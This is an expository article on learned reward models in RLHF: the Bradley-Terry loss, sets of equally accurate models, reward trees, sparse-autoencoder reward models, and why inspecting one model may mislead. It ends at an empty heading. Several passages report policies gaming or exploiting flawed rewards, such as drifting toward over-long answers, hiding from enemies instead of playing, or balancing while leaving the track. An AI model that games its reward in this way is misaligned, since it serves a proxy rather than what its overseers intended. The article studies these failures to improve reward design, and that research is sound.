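# Many equally accurate reward models and the limits of inspecting just one

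## Reward models, preference data and sets of equally accurate models

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that scores an AI system's outputs or behaviour. Developers use one when they cannot write down what makes an output good but people can recognise a good one. The model takes in a question and a candidate answer and returns a single number, and a training procedure then adjusts the system so that its answers earn higher numbers. The rule by which the system chooses what to do is its policy, and training a policy against a learned reward is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF that the reward model supplies the reward, as the rules do in a board game, and that developers have to learn the model from people's preferences.

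Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so a developer has good reason to inspect the reward model first. Some reward models are interpretable, meaning that a person can follow how they reach a score. For example, a reward tree is a decision tree with a reward at each leaf. But many reward models usually fit the same preference judgements about equally well, and these models can reward different things.

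### From judgements to scores

Preference data are records of which of two outputs a person judged better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes each record as a triple of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. *RENEW* (2026) instead compares short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and uses a label of 0.5 for a pair that the judge found equally good. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that developers collect comparisons because judging answers is much easier than writing a good one from scratch.

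The standard route from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks item A over item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), lets the scores take any value, positive or negative, which suits a neural network. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then leaves

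P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two points 88 per cent.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable. For each comparison it computes

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

and adjusts the reward model to bring the average down. With natural logarithms, a two-point lead for the preferred answer costs 0.13, a tie costs 0.69, and a two-point lead for the wrong answer costs 2.13.

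The formula uses only the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, explains that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to every score therefore leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. This means a raw score has no fixed meaning. In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one open reward model to score three public sets of comparisons. The rejected answers in one set averaged 12.08 points, while the preferred answers in another averaged −4.23. The researchers warn against ranking the sets by these averages, because the scores have no shared zero.

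Developers instead judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons (ones not used in training) in which it scores the preferred item higher. A tie counts as half, so guessing earns 50 per cent. A reward model cannot reach perfect accuracy where people disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators agree with one another only about 63 per cent of the time on Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of comparisons. If two annotators judge independently and agree that often, no reward model can expect to match more than about 75 per cent of their individual labels. Lambert calls accuracy on such tests "a proxy for a proxy", since it measures how well a model classifies preferences, not how good a policy it will train.

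### Where learned rewards are in use

A developer who can check an answer with a program has little reason to learn a reward for it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit. In 2026, training on mathematics and coding relies largely on automatic checks. For open-ended work, developers can instead use a learned reward model or an AI grader, which is a language model that marks an answer against each criterion in a written rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how the marks are combined into a single reward.

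The Amazon recipe uses all three. After an imitation stage, Chang and colleagues train on reasoning and code with automatic verifiers, on instruction following with a rubric grader, and then on tasks that require tools. RLHF against a learned Bradley-Terry reward model comes last, because the policy can game this reward, and a long run gives it more time to do so. That stage raised the model's win rate on a creative writing test from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent. The reward model was weak on a more varied set of prompts, where the reward crept up while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, so the team dropped those prompts.

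Other developers have moved to generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, cites several studies in which these generalise better than Bradley-Terry models, and the later *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses one to pick the best of several candidate replies for its training data. Written reasoning needs care as an explanation, because a reward model can reach the right preference by flawed logic. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) added a second verifier to catch such cases, which a count of correct verdicts would have missed. This improved results by 0.5 to 3 per cent on every benchmark.

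### Many models, one accuracy

Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories of what happened. In Breiman's simplest example, a search for the best regression on five of thirty variables has about 140,000 candidates, and many of them usually come within one per cent of the lowest error. Breiman illustrates this with three such equations, which use fourteen different variables between them, so a reader would draw a different conclusion from each about which variables matter.

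Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into a definition. Choose a class F of models, a measure of error, a reference model f₀ and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε }.

The set contains every model in a chosen class F whose error exceeds the reference model's by no more than ε. The reference is commonly the best model found so far. For reward models, F might be all reward trees with at most ten leaves, or all weighted sums of a few features, and the error might be one minus the accuracy, or the Bradley-Terry loss. The population version of the definition averages the error over the full data distribution, while the empirical version uses the error on the sample at hand. Only the empirical version can be calculated directly.

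Researchers have to choose ε themselves, because the mathematics does not fix it. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) calls the choice application dependent, and many studies use one per cent. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) instead base it on the size of the test, grouping two models together when the data do not show, at the 95 per cent level, that one is better. They trained 50 copies of each of their medical image classifiers, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. Accuracy on one small dataset differed by as much as 16 per cent between copies, but only two of the 1,000 models in their main experiments fell outside the statistically indistinguishable range. The same reasoning applies to reward models. One that ranks 75 per cent of 1,000 held-out pairs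 correctly has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a rival at 74 per cent.

Multiplicity, the existence of several models with about equal accuracy that differ in structure or in predictions, can be high in one respect and low in another. For example, the models in a large Rashomon set may disagree little. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) distinguish the number of good models from whether those models give different predictions and whether they reach the same prediction from different features. In pools of 100 neural networks, varying the starting weights often produced smaller Rashomon sets than varying the order of the data, but more disagreement among the models in them.

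### Ten comparisons

For example, suppose a developer is training a reward model on ten comparisons between answers to factual questions. In eight, the preferred answer is longer and better sourced. In one, it is longer but worse sourced, and in the last, it is shorter but better sourced. The developer measures length in hundreds of words and sourcing by the number of sources, and the two answers in each pair differ by exactly one unit on each measure. No answer is longer than 500 words.

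A reward based only on length ranks nine of the ten pairs correctly, missing the one in which the shorter answer won. A reward based only on sourcing also gets nine, missing the one in which the worse-sourced answer won. A reward that adds the two with equal weight ties on those two pairs and gets the other eight right, so it also scores nine if each tie counts as half a point. All three rewards then score a new pair: a 1,000-word answer with no sources and an ordinary 400-word answer with four sources.

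| Reward | Accuracy | Ordinary answer | Very long answer, no sources | Probability that the long answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 9/10 | 4 | 10 | 99.8% |
| Sourcing alone | 9/10 | 4 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Length plus sourcing | 9/10 | 8 | 10 | 88% |

The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference in scores. Under the equal sum, the long answer would tie with the ordinary one if it were 800 words long, and lose if it were shorter.

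Many other rewards are as accurate as these three. A reward that gives length a weight a and sourcing a weight b scores 9/10 whenever a + b is above zero. No weighted sum can do better, because the two awkward pairs place exactly opposite requirements on the weights. The Rashomon set is therefore infinite even with a tolerance of zero, and it includes the reward with a = 2 and b = −1, which takes off a point for every source.

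Accuracy is a coarse measure, and some of these equally accurate rewards differ in training loss. The best versions of length alone and sourcing alone each have an average loss of 0.325, while the loss of the equal sum approaches 0.139 as its weights are scaled up. A Rashomon set based on loss with a tolerance of 0.05 would therefore exclude both single-feature rewards, although a set based on accuracy includes them. A report of such a set needs to state the error measure as well as the tolerance. In this example, though, the case for equal weights depends on two of the ten judgements.

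Real preference data have the same entanglement. In the three public sets that Chang and colleagues examined, the preferred answers were longer on average than the rejected ones. In one set, the preferred answers averaged 1,055 tokens (word fragments) and the rejected ones 624. A developer cannot tell from these averages whether people liked the length itself or something that tends to come with it.

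### Where the multiplicity comes from

Some of the variety is harmless. Doubling every score in the length reward, or adding ten points to every answer to a particular question, doesn't change how the reward ranks policies. Rewards related in this way are called equivalent, and for certain changes of this kind there is a proof that the ranking stays the same. Comparing the raw scores of equivalent rewards can still be misleading. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports ten reward models, trained on the same preference data from the same base model, whose scores for a single answer had a variance of between 3 and 14. Some of this wide spread could come from different zero points, which don't affect any preference. Stronger evidence of disagreement would be if the models differed in the score gap they gave between two answers to the same question.

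When data are few or noisy, by contrast, the competing rewards really do conflict. With only ten comparisons, a score of 9/10 is statistically compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55 to above 99 per cent. One hasty judgement could also change the result. If the judge in the one pair where the shorter answer won had hurried and picked the longer one, length alone would have scored 10/10 and sourcing alone 8/10, and the developer would have concluded that people like long answers. Noise on this scale is common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists time pressure, cultural context and ambiguity among its causes, and adds that a labeller may reward confidence even in a wrong answer. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that, in specific cases, noisier outcomes go with larger Rashomon sets. More comparisons of the same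 kind help, because a thousand pairs in which length and sourcing conflict would show fairly well how people trade one against the other.

More preference pairs from the same pool would not help with inputs that the pool never covered. Suppose one reward model rewards length only up to 500 words, while another rewards length without a limit. No answer in the developer's pool is longer than 500 words, so the two agree on every pair drawn from it, and a million further pairs would not distinguish them. On a 1,000-word answer, however, the capped model gives 5 points and the other gives 10. This is an example of underspecification, in which neither the training data nor the held-out tests settle how a model behaves on other inputs. Held-out accuracy cannot reveal it. Rudin and colleagues point out that the usual trust in a good test score assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution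 as the training data.

RLHF puts that assumption under strain because training moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, which may look unlike anything the annotators saw. This creates a distribution shift, a change between the inputs a model was fitted to and those it later receives. A policy that trains against the length reward will drift towards 1,000-word answers if it can produce them, and the candidate rewards give different scores to answers that long. Amazon's team guarded against this kind of drift by lowering the reward model's score for over-long answers in their final stage, after earlier stages had made answers longer without making them correspondingly more useful.

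### Four claims

Suppose the training run happened to return the length reward, in a readable form that gives one point per hundred words and nothing for sources. A developer who reads it might draw any of four conclusions, and much of the dispute over inspecting reward models depends on which conclusion each person has in mind.

The developer might draw a conclusion only about what this model rewards. If the model is fully interpretable, that conclusion is safe, even for answers unlike any in the data. The rule gives the 1,000-word answer 10 points whether or not anyone collected a comparison like it, and other equally accurate models don't change that score.

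Drawing a conclusion about what people value is a much larger step. The sourcing reward fits the same ten judgements equally well, so we cannot tell from the text of the length reward alone that the judges cared about length. Better data would help but not settle the question, because the instructions, the interface and the labeller's mood also affect the labels. Lambert observes that outsiders mostly cannot check whether a commercial model reflects the specification its annotators worked from.

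A developer may also want to know how an agent trained on this reward will behave. That depends on the reward model, but also on where the policy starts, which answers it can produce, how long training runs, and how strongly a penalty holds it near its starting point. Accuracy is an unreliable guide here too. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the judge with the highest accuracy on fixed comparisons did not train the best policy. Another experiment showed a reversal that the judge's accuracy could not have predicted. A policy trained by an improved judge rose to 803 on the study's reference rating and then fell to 501, by which point a policy trained by the unimproved judge was at 542.

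Retraining may change which rule a model learns. Breiman found that removing a random two or three per cent of the training data could produce a decision tree quite different from the original, with almost the same test error. In the ten-comparison case, changing one judgement is enough to break the tie. If a developer publishes the length rule as an account of "the" reward model, that account may no longer describe the model after the next update.

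Establishing one of these claims does not establish the others. If hurried annotators consistently favoured longer answers, every retraining might produce a model that rewards length. That interpretation would be stable across retrainings but wrong about what people value on reflection. Lockfisch and colleagues found the same pattern in their medical images, where every model in the set misclassified some images in the same way.

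## The case for reading one interpretable reward model

Suppose the training run returns the length reward, and the developer reads it before using it. Every score the policy receives will come from the length reward, so a fault there can affect the policy whatever equally accurate models, such as the sourcing reward, would have rewarded. This is the strongest argument for reading a single model. It holds as long as the account of what this model rewards is true, regardless of what people value or what a retrained model would look like.

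Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, suggest reading the reward rather than the trained policy because a goal can be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can't predict the turns but can predict the destination. Michaud and colleagues expect agents to grow more complex while human objectives stay about as complex as they are now, which would make rewards even easier to read relative to policies. Reading the reward also helps to explain why a trained agent behaves badly, since its behaviour often doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to optimise it.

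Having many good models to choose from can even help this approach, because a developer may be able to pick a readable one and lose little accuracy. Reward trees give the most direct test of this.

### How a reward tree is built

A reward tree assigns each moment of behaviour to a leaf by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an aircraft is below an altitude of 50. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced an algorithm for learning such trees from comparisons between trajectories, which are recorded stretches of behaviour, and *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refined it. The tests have no gradient, so the tree can't be trained the way neural networks usually are, and optimising the whole tree at once would take too much computation. The algorithm therefore works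 in four steps.

It first estimates a return, or total reward, for each trajectory. To do this, it fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the trajectories as the items and the returns as their scores.

The second step turns these returns into rewards for the leaves. The algorithm spreads each return evenly over the time steps of its trajectory, and then gives each leaf the average of the steps that fall into it:

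reward of a leaf = sum over trajectories of (return ÷ length) × (share of the leaf's time steps that come from that trajectory).

Suppose a good trajectory has a return of 20 over ten steps, or 2 per step, and a poor one has a return of 0. A leaf with six steps from the good trajectory and two from the poor one gets a reward of (6 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 1.5.

The even spread is an assumption, because people compared whole trajectories and the comparisons don't show which moments they liked. Bewley and Lecue tried fitting the leaf rewards by least squares instead, but that gave extreme rewards to leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited, even if the visit lasted a single step. Neural reward models have the same problem. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons between clips do not uniquely determine the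 reward at each step. Its model penalises large or rapidly changing rewards and learns to predict the reasons people give for their preferences.

The third step grows the tree from a single leaf. The algorithm tries every leaf, every feature and every candidate threshold, and adds the split that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted preferences. The original version chose splits that reduced the variance of the returns within each leaf, which was faster but less direct. Growth stops when no single split reduces the errors, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

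Finally, the algorithm prunes the tree. It removes one rule at a time until a single leaf is left, each time choosing the removal that costs the least accuracy. From this sequence of shrinking trees it keeps the one with the lowest value of

errors + α × number of leaves,

where a larger α favours smaller trees. In the refined version, the whole procedure repeats after every episode of the agent's training. The agent produces a new trajectory, the judge compares it with some earlier ones, and the algorithm grows a new tree from scratch. Building on the existing tree had tended to lock in poor early rules.

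### What the trees cost in performance

Bewley and colleagues tested the method in a flight simulator on three tasks: flying in formation, chasing an aircraft that moves erratically, and approaching a runway. Instead of a human judge, a program with a known reward formula supplied 1,000 preferences over 200 trajectories. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

They measured regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that uses the true formula directly. They divided this by the regret of an agent that acts at random, so a score of 0 means the agent does as well as one using the true formula, and 1 means it does no better than random.

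| Task | Neural network, median | Tree, median | Tree, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | −0.011 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.011 |

The trees had around 20 leaves, few enough for a person to read. With the median tree, the agent's performance fell 4 to 12 per cent of the way from that of an agent using the true formula to random behaviour, while the neural networks caused almost no loss. A negative figure means the agent did slightly better than one using the true formula. The researchers suggest this happens because a learned reward sometimes gives more helpful guidance along the way.

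On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the direction of preferences more accurately than the neural networks did, but led to higher regret. Part of the trees' lead in accuracy may be an artefact, because the algorithm chooses splits by counting errors in predicted direction, and the count includes the preferences used for fitting. Even so, this is another case where the more accurate model did not produce the better policy. A preference depends only on which trajectory has the higher total reward, whereas an agent planning its next action uses the size of the reward at each step. Two models can therefore rank trajectories about equally well but differ in how closely they match the true reward at each step.

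The trees performed well even with poor data. Regret did not rise much until the judge got about 20 per cent of comparisons wrong, and a quarter of the usual data was enough to avoid a major drop in performance. As the data got worse, the gap between trees and neural networks tended to shrink.

### Faults that readers found in the trees

In the RoboCar task, a simulated car must drive to a randomly placed goal. Bewley and Lecue collected preferences from 62 people over a fixed set of recordings, fitted a tree, and trained agents on it. The agents sometimes reached the goal and sometimes did not move towards it.

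Bewley and Lecue found the reason by reading the tree. Its first two rules sensibly gave the largest reward within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one within 5.84 units. But further away, the tree penalised the car for leaving a corridor that extended about 1.7 units on either side of its starting line. Inside the corridor, it rewarded the car for facing away from the goal.

The corridor rule came from the recordings. The car always started facing right, so it reached the goal more easily when the goal was also on the right, and most successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. The algorithm spreads credit evenly over time, so it gave staying in the corridor credit for successes that it coincided with but didn't cause. This is known as causal confusion.

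The tree also helped to explain how training went wrong. In one run, the agent learned by about episode 50 to avoid the penalised regions, and it explored less from then on. Its visits to the goal peaked around episode 700 of 1,000 and then fell. Bewley and Lecue compared two episodes from near the end of the run, both in the top tenth by learned reward. In one, the car collected the rewards for approaching and reaching the goal. In the other, it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it. This difference was clear from the list of leaves each episode visited, but not from the total reward.

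RoboCar shows that a tree can explain a failure people have already seen, and a lunar landing task shows how such an explanation can guide a repair. The first lunar landing tree, learned from one person's feedback, gave high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. Bewley and Lecue had stopped updating the reward after 100 episodes. They ran the task again with the same number of judgements spread over more of the training, so the person could react to the agent's later behaviour. The new tree penalised descending faster than a set speed, and the landings became softer.

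The Chase task allows a closer check, because the true reward is known exactly. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, give the formula:

reward = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50).

The learning algorithm chose from 30 features without access to the formula. Its 17-leaf tree used all four features in the formula, broadly in the right direction. The tree included the altitude limit of 50, and the agent broke that limit in only eight of 500 flights. But the ideal distance was 20, and the tree's lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so none of its distance rules could distinguish 20 from 40, a difference worth 20 points under the true formula. The tree also used features that were not in the formula, such as the closing speed of the two aircraft.

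A reader can trace these rules back to the judgements behind them. One leaf gave a high reward to a moment when the target was more than 73 units away. It contained a single time step, from the eighth-best flight in the data, so its reward came from the quality of that flight as a whole. The low-altitude leaf had much better support. In all 49 comparisons between a flight that entered it and one that visited the neighbouring leaf instead, the judge preferred the flight that stayed out of it.

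However, the researchers chose to analyse this tree because it had the lowest regret of the ten repeats. They do not describe the other nine, which may have had more faults or different ones. The choice also depended on knowing the true formula, which a developer working from human judgements would not have. That developer would need to know enough about flying to recognise that 43.3 was too far. The fault was harmless in this test, since the agent did slightly better than one using the true formula.

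### Differentiable trees and the CartPole test

Trees of this kind need someone to supply meaningful features, such as distance and altitude. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, wanted trees that could work directly from images. They replaced each yes-or-no test with a probability of going left:

p(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w · x + b))).

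Here x is the input, w and b are learned numbers, and β sets how sharp the test is. An input now reaches each leaf with a probability equal to the product of the probabilities along the path to that leaf. Small changes to w and b produce small changes in the reward, so the whole tree can train at once on the Bradley-Terry loss.

The finished tree can compute a reward in two ways. The soft output averages the rewards of all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. The hard output uses only the reward of the most probable leaf. If an input has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 40 per cent chance of reaching a leaf worth 0, the soft output is 0.6 and the hard output is 1. A person can trace a hard output to a few decisions, but a soft output depends on every leaf in the tree.

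Kalra and Brown first tried this on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves along a track to balance a pole. The true reward was one point for each step with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The preferences compared recordings of a cart moving at random. In these, the pole usually fell long before the cart neared the end of the track, so the preferences carried very little information about the cart's position.

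The resulting tree had three tests and four leaves. Kalra and Brown plotted each test as a heatmap over pole angle and cart position. The tests depended mostly on the angle, and none of them marked the ends of the track. The researchers then trained policies and scored them on the true reward, with a maximum of 200:

| Starting position | Tree, soft output | Tree, hard output | Neural network | True reward |
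|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| At the edge of the track | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

From a normal start, the policy trained on the tree's hard output scored perfectly, so its score revealed no fault. From the edge of the track, it balanced the pole but failed to keep the cart within bounds. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment. The neural network's policy also failed at the edge, so the fault came from the data, not from using a tree. But a person could see the fault in the tree before training any policy, whereas the neural network's fault showed only after a policy was trained and tested.

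This is good evidence that a small tree can expose a serious fault, but weaker evidence that a developer would find one in practice. Kalra and Brown knew the true reward and knew that their recordings were biased. The fault was also a missing rule, which is probably harder to notice than a strange rule. A developer could guard against overlooking a missing rule by writing down what the reward should depend on before looking at the tree.

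Atari games were harder because the input was raw video. To interpret a test in the tree, Kalra and Brown sorted game frames by their probability of being sent left and looked at the frames at both extremes. In Breakout, where the player scores by hitting bricks with a ball, the tree rewarded frames with many missing bricks and showed no sign of detecting a hit. In Beam Rider, it gave full reward when the player was about to hit an enemy ship and none during the yellow flash that marks the hit. A similar flash appears when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently failed to distinguish the two.

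Agents trained on the Beam Rider trees moved to one end of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. Agents trained on a neural network reward did the same, but Kalra and Brown had been able to spot the problem only in the trees. Reading these trees takes more guesswork than reading a threshold on a named feature, because a person has to work out what the frames at each extreme have in common.

The trees also became harder to read as the tasks became more complex. On a grid of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, a tree with three tests was easy to follow, and policies trained on its hard output earned 95 per cent of the best possible return. With all ten digits, the tree needed four levels of tests. Policies trained on its hard output still earned 93 per cent, but Kalra and Brown found it difficult to tell exactly how the tree sorted the images.

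On the Atari games, the best tree results came from the soft output. In Beam Rider, the best soft version averaged 94.9 over the middle half of runs, compared with 64.1 for the best hard version and 254.9 for the neural network. This is a problem for the main argument for reading a single model. A developer who reads the hard version of a tree because it is clearer, but trains the agent on the soft version because it works better, is no longer reading the reward that trains the agent.

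### Reading a language model's reward

A decision tree over a few named features can't judge an essay, so the reward model for a chatbot is usually a large language model with a final layer that outputs a score. Some reward models, such as ArmoRM, first score several named attributes, but they need human ratings for each attribute and do not show how they compute each score.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, with a model called SARM. A language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept that a person can name.

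Zhang and colleagues built SARM in two stages. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of general text. They used only the model's state at the end of each sentence, so that the features would reflect the meaning of a passage rather than a single word. For the larger of their two Llama models, the autoencoder had 65,536 features, and at most 192 could be active at once.

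They then discarded the layers above the middle one and trained the rest as a reward model on a public set of 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …,

where z is how active a feature is and w is its learned weight. Most of the terms are zero for any one answer, so a developer can list the features that raised or lowered its score.

Many of the weights look reasonable. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088. Developers can also change a weight directly. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose, and the scores of other answers barely changed.

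This readability did not reduce accuracy. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, ahead of every other model in the comparison, including one with 70 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. Sparse features therefore seem to avoid much of the performance loss that trees show on hard tasks.

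However, the explanation is less complete than a tree's. The weighted sum is exact, but half of a language model computes its features, and a person can't read that part. The feature names are also only summaries that GPT-4o wrote from examples of text that activated each feature, and some fit loosely. One of the three examples for a feature named "Ethical considerations" is the stock phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who saw the name and the feature's positive weight might conclude that SARM rewards ethical care, when it may partly reward polite endings.

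Zhang and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed during the second stage of training but continued to train the layers beneath it. The autoencoder had learned to separate concepts in the original model's activity, so it may separate them less cleanly once training changes that activity.

A plausible name for a feature can be misleading. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model's high-reward and low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. The features largely tracked whether the model had produced a complete answer, though they seemed to separate good reasoning from bad. A simple method based on word frequencies also separated the high-reward attempts from the low-reward ones fairly well.

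Other researchers have used sparse features in ways that need less retraining. *SparseRM* (2025) keeps only features related to preferences and trains a single scoring layer on them, with less than one per cent of the usual number of trainable parameters. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined an existing reward model. They looked for features that were much more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and used GPT-4o to pick out 32 that clearly concerned safety. To check GPT-4o's judgement, they also had people rate 500 random features. The human and GPT-4o ratings agreed exactly on more than 80 per cent of these features and never differed by more than two points on a five-point scale.

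Shi and colleagues then tested whether these features were useful. They used the features to find the 4 per cent of training pairs that did least for safety, removed them, and trained new reward models on the rest. Accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 92.3 to 94.2 per cent for a small model and from 94.9 to 96.5 per cent for a larger one. Removing the same number of pairs at random gave 93.0 and 94.3 per cent. In another test, corrupting a small share of the pairs selected using the features lowered safety accuracy but barely changed accuracy on ordinary chat. Both results suggest that the features identify the data from which a reward model learns about safety.

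Sparse features can also help correct a known bias. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with headings and other formatting and one in plain text. They then switched off the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Without any retraining, this raised accuracy on the hardest comparisons in a test of sensitivity to style by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar method to detect and correct a reward model's reliance on unreliable features.

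But these tools don't work equally well in every part of a reward model. Sun and colleagues used autoencoders made for the original language model, and these stopped working reliably after the first ten layers. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found that in a widely used reward model with 32 layers, the gap between preferred and rejected answers reached half its final size only about 90 per cent of the way through. Formatting shows up early, so SteerRM could find it. Finding a bias that forms in the later layers would require an autoencoder trained on the reward model itself, as in SAFER.

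Nadaf also compared two ways to rank the parts of a reward model by importance. The first calculates how much each part adds to the final score. The second swaps a part's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and measures how much the score changes. The rank correlation between the two methods was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in the other, so the calculated contributions did not predict the effects of swapping.

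This finding applies to attempts to explain an ordinary reward model by adding up the contributions of its layers. It doesn't apply to the last step of SARM, because no layers come after the weighted sum. Removing a feature from that sum changes the score by exactly that feature's share.

### When nothing looks wrong

Finding a fault in a reward model gives a developer something to fix, but finding none is harder to interpret. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give developers "a false sense of security", because the methods can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to.

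Michaud and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the reward in a simple grid, where an agent earns one point for moving onto a goal block. The network learned from true reward values, which are better data than human comparisons usually provide. They then measured which pixels affected its output most. The pattern suggested that the network had learned the wrong rule and predicted a point whenever no goal block was visible. In the training data, a missing block nearly always meant that the agent was covering it.

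They confirmed this with pictures that could not occur in the original grid. When they removed the goal block, the network gave nearly a full point. When they added a second block and placed the agent on one of the two, it gave almost nothing. They needed these tests to establish the rule because the pixel map had only suggested what to test.

Even so, policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, both in the original grid and in a new grid with two goals. The wrong rule would cause trouble only in particular circumstances, such as in a grid with an object that deleted every goal block. The learned reward would lead the agent straight to that object, and the agent would earn no true reward. A developer who judged the model only by its policies would have missed this fault. Reading the rule would have revealed it, but the developer could not have told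 from the rule alone whether it would do any harm.

The warning applies less strongly to a small tree. A developer can check every rule in a tree with 17 leaves, so the main dangers are overlooking a missing rule and not knowing that a threshold is wrong. The warning applies fully to SARM, which has tens of thousands of features. Only some have descriptions, and a language model wrote those. A developer who reads the 20 largest weights and finds nothing objectionable has checked only a small part of what the model can reward.

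## The case that one model out of many shows too little

Suppose a developer has a reward tree small enough to check in full and has understood every rule in it. The training run could still have returned a different tree with about the same accuracy. The developer would then have read different rules and perhaps drawn different conclusions. This worry leads to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

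1. The preference data fit many reward models about equally well.
2. These models reach their scores in different ways, so a reader would find different reasons in each.
3. Something incidental, such as the random seed, the sample of comparisons or the order of a search, determines which model the developer gets.
4. The reasons in that model may therefore reflect an accident of training and not what people value.

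Most of the evidence for the premises comes from classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and not from reward models.

### Breiman's objection

Breiman aimed the argument at statisticians' habit of choosing a simple equation, such as a linear regression, checking that it fitted the data, and then reading its coefficients as facts about the world. He objected that such conclusions "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism".

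Suppose two statisticians fit different kinds of model to the same data. Both models pass the standard checks of fit, but they describe differently how the inputs produce the outcome. The statisticians can't use the checks to choose between the models, because each check gives only a pass or a fail, and models seldom fail when there are many variables.

Breiman's three regression equations show how differently models of similar accuracy can describe the same data. Only one variable appears in more than one equation, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

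According to Breiman, many models have about the same error, so a slight change in the data can make a different one the best. Models with similar error can have very different forms, which is why losing a little data could produce such a different decision tree.

Simplifying a model can make the problem worse. There are 1,365 ways to keep four variables out of fifteen, and Breiman warned that a small change in the data will very possibly change which four are kept. Developers who cut features to make a reward model easier to understand face the same risk.

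Readers can easily infer more from a model than it shows. To study delays in Colorado's criminal courts, Breiman grew a large decision tree and showed it to the state's judges. One split marked out District N as slower than the rest. On the way out, one judge told another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." Breiman tells the story to illustrate how readable trees are, but the split showed only that the district helped to predict delay, not that anyone there was to blame.

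These examples make the argument plausible but don't show how common the problem is. The three equations are illustrations, and Breiman describes the tree and network experiments in only a sentence or two each.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

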